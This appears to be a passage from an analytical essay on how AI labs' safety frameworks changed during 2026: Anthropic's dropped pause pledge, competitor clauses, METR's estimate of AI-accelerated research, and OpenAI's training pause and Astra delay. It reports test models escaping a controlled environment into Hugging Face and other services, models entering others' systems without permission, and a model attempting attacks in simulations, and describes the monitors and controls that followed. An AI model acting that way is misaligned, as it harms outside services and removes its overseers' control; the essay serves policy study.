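By early 2026 a different threshold was causing trouble. In version 2.1 Anthropic had split its threshold for automating AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one when it could do the whole job of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper one when it could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model crossed the lower one, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

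On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the old policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans don't require it to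 stop training or hold back a model, though an appendix keeps three narrower commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets that the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". A risk report, due every three to six months, must cover the dangers of the company's models and explain why the benefits justify those dangers. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

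Anthropic dropped the entry-level research threshold when it rewrote its policy, two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it. Part of the duty attached to the threshold remains, because risk reports must cover sabotage by any model the company relies on heavily.

Anthropic mainly justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. Suppose four labs are level and one stops for six months to build safeguards while the others carry on. The labs with the weakest protections then set the pace. The lab that stopped falls behind, and without the strongest models to study, its safety research and influence suffer. After six months, the world has the same dangerous models it would have had anyway.

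This argument is strongest for dangers that any lab's model would bring, and much weaker for dangers that come from one particular model. If a rival is already selling a model that helps people make weapons, withholding another one protects few people. But if Anthropic's own model might sabotage its work, or thieves might steal its weights, a rival's carelessness does not make either event less harmful. The argument also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and other labs to act too. It reported in 2026 that this had mostly failed, because its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. For example, it had backed a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but stronger models were already out by the time such studies finished.

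Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So no rival had forced the company to choose between pausing and falling behind. It is better to change a rule before a crisis than during one, and a company that expects to break a promise should admit it early. But because Anthropic changed the rule early, nobody will find out whether it would have kept this promise. The company kept the sentence containing "has not yet arisen" when it revised the policy in July.

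Anthropic also cited governments' slow action and a political climate that had turned against regulation. To support its doubt that one company could build the stronger safeguards alone, it pointed to a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security able to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it rejected the option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, because that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

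### The month of the rewrite

Anthropic faced strong competition in February 2026 and was well funded. It released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the same day that OpenAI released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. A week later it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Neither event was the kind of pressure spike that would test a promise, since Anthropic's newest model was competitive and, by the company's own account, had crossed no new threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave *Time* magazine a more general reason for changing the promise, saying that one-sided commitments did not make sense while competitors were racing ahead.

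Anthropic also faced more immediate political pressure. On 24 February, the day its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until that Friday to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept its limits on military use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not deal with military use, so rewriting it did not meet any of the Pentagon's demands, though some coverage conflated the policy change with the dispute.

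In one week, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to give anything up to keep it, and kept another promise at great sacrifice. One difference is that refusing the Pentagon worked whether or not any other lab refused. Anthropic could guarantee that its own model would not run an autonomous weapon, but not that a pause would make anyone safer.

### Whether it had ever been a promise

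Karnofsky defended the rewrite on LessWrong the day it appeared. Critics replied that Anthropic staff had for years described the policy as binding, and some written evidence supported them. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay that Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger posted on the same forum in October 2023, presented policies like Anthropic's as a better route to a pause than a general moratorium. The company's changelog refers to "our commitment" not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards.

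Karnofsky replied that such a new kind of policy was bound to change, which was consistent with the escape clauses he had recommended in 2024. He is an Anthropic employee and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. His reply addresses whether the company was entitled to change its policy, and it was, because every version allowed for amendment. It is a weaker answer to people who trusted the company because they believed the pause was fixed. It was wrong to call the pause "binding" if staff knew that the board could remove it.

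Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change showed that Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting, but feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

If GovAI is right that the threat of a costly pause discourages a lab from declaring that its model has crossed a threshold, removing the pause should make the lab more candid about its models. That is an advantage, but the lab would be more candid only because an admission now does it much less harm.

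### Six months of revisions

In its first risk report under the new policy, Anthropic argued that the chance of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the survey too small and too coarse to support much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

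Anthropic has done better on its public goals. By April it had started the ambitious security research projects it had promised. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also set out in February to build an internal method as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. It finished on 6 October 2026, ahead of its target of 1 January 2027. The company chose and graded these goals itself, and it had been only moderately confident of reaching the jailbreak goal.

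It also revised the policy four more times between April and July:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, a freedom close to the one it used days later when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said this matched the real danger better. It also looks harder to cross.
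- Version 3.4 (8 July) cut the number of employees entitled to the unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth.

### The threshold of November 2026

Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic has rewritten three times since withdrawing its pause commitment, counting version 3.0. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether that meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose progress, which is harder to double. In version 3.4, it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools, because the threshold is meant to mark the point where AI starts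 to improve itself at a dramatic and growing rate.

Doubling the rate of AI progress is hard because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" this pace and compare it with both the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI and the progress it would expect now without that help. A model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

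Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how quickly the company was improving its models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The study's main benchmark measure gave 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

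Those estimates are too rough to settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, thought it had. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the new pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and on that comparison 1.9 is nearly enough. Comparing the new pace with the pace Anthropic would have reached without AI makes the threshold harder to meet. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that.

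METR also found that Anthropic's public account had been too mild. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but METR calculated that a figure in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

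Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. So competition, which Anthropic had given as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, also limited what the public could learn about whether a pause was due.

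Anthropic made its decision public in the paperwork for its stock market listing. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But the filing does not identify the future models or the speed-up Anthropic expects from them, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

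The announcement placed little burden on Anthropic under its own rules. Version 3.4 attaches five plans to the threshold. Anthropic will carry out the security research it began in April, keep central logs of all important AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, and systematically examine its models for dangerous tendencies. It will also maintain the jailbreak-finding method it finished in October, and report on all of this with outside review. The commitments in the appendix can require a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards. The most immediate new duty concerns the next risk report, due by February 2027. If the company's officers judge that the report's redactions would stop an outside reader from assessing its conclusions, an independent reviewer must examine the full text and publish its findings.

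Version 2.2 would have required much more. Its upper research threshold called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, including protection of the model's weights against theft by governments, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards. It had never finished writing the ASL-4 standard, and by February 2026 it doubted that one company could meet such standards alone. Its lawyers might have argued that merely expecting future models to cross the threshold did not yet trigger the requirements, and the old policy had an exception for cases where a rival had already crossed a threshold without protection. Unless the argument or the exception applied, Anthropic would have had to stop work on the models it expected to cross the threshold, or change the rule as they approached it.

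Stopping would have hurt Anthropic's competitive position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the October filing, reports that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei had been publicly calling for the industry to slow down, as ABC News noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) when METR published its findings. But according to Mowshowitz, the filing makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Version 3.4 was still the current policy in early December.

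## Clauses that let a lab lower its safeguards when a rival does

Several labs have safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their own models' risk with that of competitors' models. Some of these competitor clauses would let a lab relax almost any safeguard, while others set conditions that would be hard to meet.

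All of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. A lab can measure this against the tools people had in 2021, its own previous model, or whatever a competitor released last month. Only the last baseline gets worse when a rival is careless. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and object only to using competitors as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

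### OpenAI's clause, step by step

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, for instance, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate.

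OpenAI's clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this, though the framework gives no method for doing so. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in that area of capability, so a rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. Read literally, the clause also covers Critical models, so OpenAI could use it to weaken its duty to halt development.

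OpenAI may make the adjustment only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and provide evidence that they are. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their appointee decides. The chief executive can also decide without the group. A board committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse the decision. In practice, the person under the most direct commercial pressure also judges whether a rival's carelessness is proven.

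A less visible provision may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses an ordinary release, one factor it weighs is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of other companies' safeguards. The clause's conditions don't apply to this assessment, so a rival's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's own look sufficient without OpenAI using the clause or announcing a change.

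### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors. The February 2025 version added that the company's use of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This wording was much looser than OpenAI's clause, because it could excuse Google DeepMind from any part of the framework if enough other companies did not adopt similar protocols.

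Google DeepMind removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version of the idea: it may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This version is easier to defend, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is easier to get. The company still argued that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

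Meta built the comparison with other models into its threshold. Under its framework of February 2025, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two labs release models that could each guide someone through the same attack, neither model is critical, because the other could still be used. This is true even if the attack would be impossible had neither lab released its model.

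Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable, so a court may not accept a lab's marginal-risk argument.

Whether a lab compares its model with rivals' in the risk threshold itself or in a separate clause also affects what the public learns. OpenAI measures its biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot change it. If OpenAI used its clause, its model would still count as High, and the company would have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards. Under Meta's test, the model might never reach the threshold, so Meta would have nothing to announce. Microsoft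 and Amazon also measure the help a model gives against other tools available now, and Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. Under the October 2024 version, if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" and would then press the US government to regulate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is fair, but the 2023 warning was much narrower.

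The February 2026 rewrite, which removed the promise to pause, also reversed the clause. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three situations in which rivals' behaviour creates a duty for Anthropic, whereas the earlier clause listed when Anthropic could relax its safeguards. Two of the three apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

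- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has such a model, or will imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and release for as long as that takes, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
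- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily have to delay.

The duty to delay when ahead requires Anthropic to give up no more than its lead. If it were six months ahead and needed nine months to show that its model was safe, it would have to stop work, but it could resume after perhaps five months, when its rivals had nearly caught up, without finishing the safety argument.

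The list omits the most dangerous situation, in which Anthropic and two rivals are all within two months of a highly capable model and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic would have no clear lead and could not show that all its competitors are careful, so neither duty to delay would apply. This is also the most likely way for competitive pressure to spike. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that it is well ahead.

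The two companies' clauses also have opposite defaults when a company cannot find out how well a rival protects its model. OpenAI must keep its own safeguards, because it cannot confirm that the rival's are weaker. Anthropic may go ahead, because it lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is not binding.

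Anthropic has stricter rules on disclosure. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, it must publish four things:

- what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and to press for regulation

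### Whether a lab has used one

Williams and colleagues discuss predicted harms but describe no case of a company lowering its safeguards because of a rival. Anthropic's current policy still describes the situation the company feared as hypothetical. Its August risk report did not need to compare the company with rivals on automated research, because both Anthropic and METR judged the catastrophic risk to be low.

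Even so, outsiders could miss a lab using such a clause. OpenAI would have to announce it, and Anthropic would have to explain its decision in a risk report. But if Meta decided that its model did not uniquely enable an attack, the public would see only a model that had not crossed a threshold. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta texts quoted here date from 2025, and any of the companies may have revised its wording since. OpenAI promised to review its framework at least once a year.

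### The case for the clauses

Suppose that labs A and B have equally capable models, and that only A filters out requests for help with biological weapons. If everyone who wants such help knows about B's model and can easily switch to it, A's filter protects nobody. The filter still blocks some requests from legitimate biologists, and testing it delays A's new releases. A might reasonably spend the filter's budget on something that does make people safer.

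Honesty is another argument for these clauses, besides Karnofsky's worry that careful labs would lose the race. Every lab can rewrite its framework, so a lab with no such clause and a strong reason to relax its safeguards will probably change the whole rule. A clause like OpenAI's at least sets conditions in advance, so the public knows what to look for.

The example of labs A and B depends on assumptions that Williams and colleagues doubt. Would-be attackers may not know which model is the least protected, and many will use the most famous one. Switching can also be hard, especially to a model that users must run on their own computers. If 30 of the 100 people would not have found B's model or bothered to switch to it, A's filter stops them. The two models may also have different strengths, so an attacker with access to both gets further than with either alone. In that case, A's filter protects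 people even from attackers who already use B's model.

### What GovAI objects to

To use a competitor clause properly, a lab has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Labs struggle to determine how capable even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, a lab would have to rely on test results that may not be comparable and publicity that may be exaggerated.

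A rival's safeguards are even harder to see, because companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons. Different techniques can also achieve the same protection. Mistakes are likely in both directions, but a lab under pressure has a motive to overrate the rival's model and underrate the rival's safeguards, since both mistakes would justify relaxing its own safeguards.

Some harms also grow with the number of people exposed, whatever rivals do. For example, chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice or worsen a user's mental illness. Suppose a model without a certain safeguard seriously harms one user in a million. A lab with 50 million users that drops the safeguard harms 50 people. If a lab with 200 million users then does the same, it harms another 200, and the first lab's decision does nothing to reduce that number.

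The same applies to the danger that a model escapes its developer's control. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two independent ones have a chance of almost 2%, and six have nearly 6%. Williams and colleagues add that these figures would be too low if several escaped models interacted and made matters worse, which they consider possible. The argument that one more unsafe model makes no difference is weakest for this risk, even though it is among those that worry labs most.

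### How the common level falls

A promise to stay safer than the laxest rival fails to prevent a race to the bottom if labs underestimate one another's safeguards. Suppose that labs A, B and C each block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. Rivals can't see some of each lab's protections, so they estimate its block rate at three points below the true figure. Each lab has promised to keep its own rate one point above its laxest rival's, and the labs take turns reviewing their safeguards.

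| Lab reviewing its safeguards | Laxest rival's true level | Level the lab measures | Lab's new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 92 | 93 |
| B | 93 | 90 | 91 |
| C | 91 | 88 | 89 |
| A | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| B | 87 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 85 | 82 | 83 |

At the start, each lab let through 5 dangerous requests in 100. After two rounds, the three labs let through 13, 15 and 17, about three times as many on average. At each step, every lab believed it was safer than its laxest rival. No single step raised a lab's rate by more than six percentage points, so each might have passed a test of whether it "meaningfully" increased the overall risk. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which many individually defensible concessions add up unnoticed.

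Exact measurement would have prevented it. With all three labs at 95, none could make the first cut, because a lab at 94 would not be safer than its rivals. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasons might help, since a rival could object if it learned that OpenAI had underrated it. But to prove its case, the rival might have to reveal the safeguards it was hiding.

A lab that has made no promise can also lead the others to lower their safeguards, even if they all measure one another perfectly. If a fourth lab blocks only 80 requests in 100, the other three may drop to 81. The decline stops there unless the fourth lab lowers its rate again, which it may well do if it markets its model as the one that refuses least.

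The quoting rule that US exchanges adopted in 2010 has a similar weakness, because a market maker's minimum bid falls with the market. But the rule sets that minimum at 8% below the best bid, so as long as one firm keeps bidding $100, every other firm's new bids must be at least $92. OpenAI's clause compares OpenAI with a less careful developer, so a single lax lab could be enough to let it lower its safeguards, even if the others are careful. Anthropic's duty to copy a competitor's better safeguards is closer to the exchanges' approach, but that duty does not necessarily require a delay.

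Exchanges later added price bands, which stop trading when buyers run out. The labs' clauses have no equivalent. The closest thing is OpenAI's condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

### A pause if everyone joins

In 2026 several lab leaders said they would support slowing down or pausing if their rivals did too. In January, a Bloomberg journalist at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so", as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Semafor reported that by July he wanted a US standards body to see new models 30 days before launch, and the labs to coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

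Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of the labs could in theory have slowed down alone at any time. But the leaders' proposals depended on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation.

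*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was the most specific about what a lab could do by itself. Amodei proposed three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for anyone else. The second is for companies in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This requires the other companies to agree and, because of antitrust law, some help from government. The third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei also stressed that slowing down did not mean halting training.

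These conditional offers matter because they suggest the labs may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab would gain by racing ahead even if all the others had stopped. The leaders say they would stop too. If they mean it, the problem is trust, because each lab needs proof that the others have stopped. Outside evaluators working in every company could provide that proof, which makes Amodei's first step more useful than it may look.

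An offer that depends on every other lab accepting requires nothing until they all do, and a single holdout can cancel it. Seventeen days after the labs' declarations, six companies signed the White House accord, which contains no promise to pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei continued to call for a slowdown but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. His one promise that does not depend on rivals is that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company would decide for itself whether that point had come.

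## Models that labs held back or delayed

In September 2026, lab leaders offered to slow down if their rivals did the same. But OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back that year without waiting for anyone else. These cases are the best evidence that labs will sometimes keep safety pledges under competitive pressure. How strong that evidence is depends on what the labs gave up and whether they acted because of a published pledge.

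| Case in 2026 | Did the lab's framework require it? | How long it lasted | Rivals at the time | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April | No | About two months | OpenAI was selling models it rated High for hacking ability | A similar model in June, with safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | No | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Anthropic said it did not need such a pause | Training resumed with more monitoring |
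| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra, August | Yes, in part | Until September | As above | Yes, with its strongest hacking abilities limited |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Arguably | For good | The biggest labs had just endorsed a slower pace | No, but a successor came out in November |

### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let them resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest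 planned run stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, so the pause probably had little effect on its revenue. If leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has said, a two-week pause is long enough to matter but too short to lose a race.

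The new monitoring may cost more in the long run. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every step as it produces text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm it was a false alarm, and should stop the activity if they can't. OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time.

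Monitoring adds an estimated 20% or so to the computing used for the inference that OpenAI monitors, where inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If inference made up 60% of the computing in a training run, monitoring would add about 12% to the total. Still, OpenAI will pay for this on every such run, and a rival that skips monitoring can train more for the same money.

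Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, although its own models had also entered other organisations' systems without permission. Both companies were slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first, but Axios noted that "neither is stopping". OpenAI's posts from August and September do not mention any rival release that it had to resist, so this was not the kind of pressure spike that would test a promise hardest.

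### An incident or a pledge

OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. The break-in better explains the training pause, since OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks after the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework required less than that. The company has to review its safeguards if it finds they are not working as expected, but it does not have to stop training. The framework also did not prevent the failure. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework matches safeguards to a model's abilities, so the safeguards can be too weak if the lab misjudges those abilities.

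Any company whose product had just broken into five outside services would have had reasons to pause, with or without a pledge, because continuing would have risked further break-ins, lawsuits and the loss of partners. A rival's new model gives a lab a reason to continue, because each week of delay then does it more commercial harm. OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a lab will stop after an accident, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a test result while a competitor was pulling ahead.

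The trading firms that left the market in 2010 were also protecting themselves from a risk they did not understand. But investors needed those firms to stay in, whereas the public wanted OpenAI to pull back. The kind of fear that makes market makers more likely to withdraw therefore makes a lab more likely to keep its promise.

### The first Critical model

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than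 High.

OpenAI was responding to test results rather than an accident, since Astra had not taken part in the July break-in. It tightened security around the model, paused Astra work that did not yet meet the stricter controls, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

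It is less clear that OpenAI did everything the framework required. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not halt development; on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold, but others had met the new standard and were running.

OpenAI could defend this in two ways. First, on 7 August it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and the framework asks for extra safeguards during development of a model heading towards that level. By 1 September, when it formally rated Astra Critical, it had safeguards that it considered good enough. Second, it could argue that the halt ended as soon as it specified the new controls, which it did when it announced the finding. Both defences fit the framework's wording, and under either one, its strictest rule applied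 for the first time without stopping all work on the model.

OpenAI resumed its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The run was for future versions of Astra, which would presumably be more capable. OpenAI said it had put new safety and security requirements in place first, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

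By then OpenAI had much stronger evidence about the model. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser-engine flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

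OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September. In the safety documentation for the launch, OpenAI (2026) called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The company had judged that its safeguards met the framework's standard for release. It did not rely on its competitor clause. It reported these safeguards and test results:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself, and separate filters might catch some of those.
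- In simulations based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did.
- Monitoring software can stop the public version in the middle of a task if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.
- Only a small group of testers got the strongest hacking abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later to more people working on defence.

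These are substantial protections, and customers as well as OpenAI bear some of the burden. But OpenAI designed the tests it reported on 1 September and decided for itself that the results were good enough.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* pointed out that OpenAI had set no launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was. The same article warned that commercial pressure might end the pause early, and cited Anthropic's retreat in February. OpenAI released the model within weeks of the warning, but on stricter terms than for any earlier model.

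### Rewriting the rules at the threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, the company was still working on the changes, although one of its models had probably reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite of the company's main security document.

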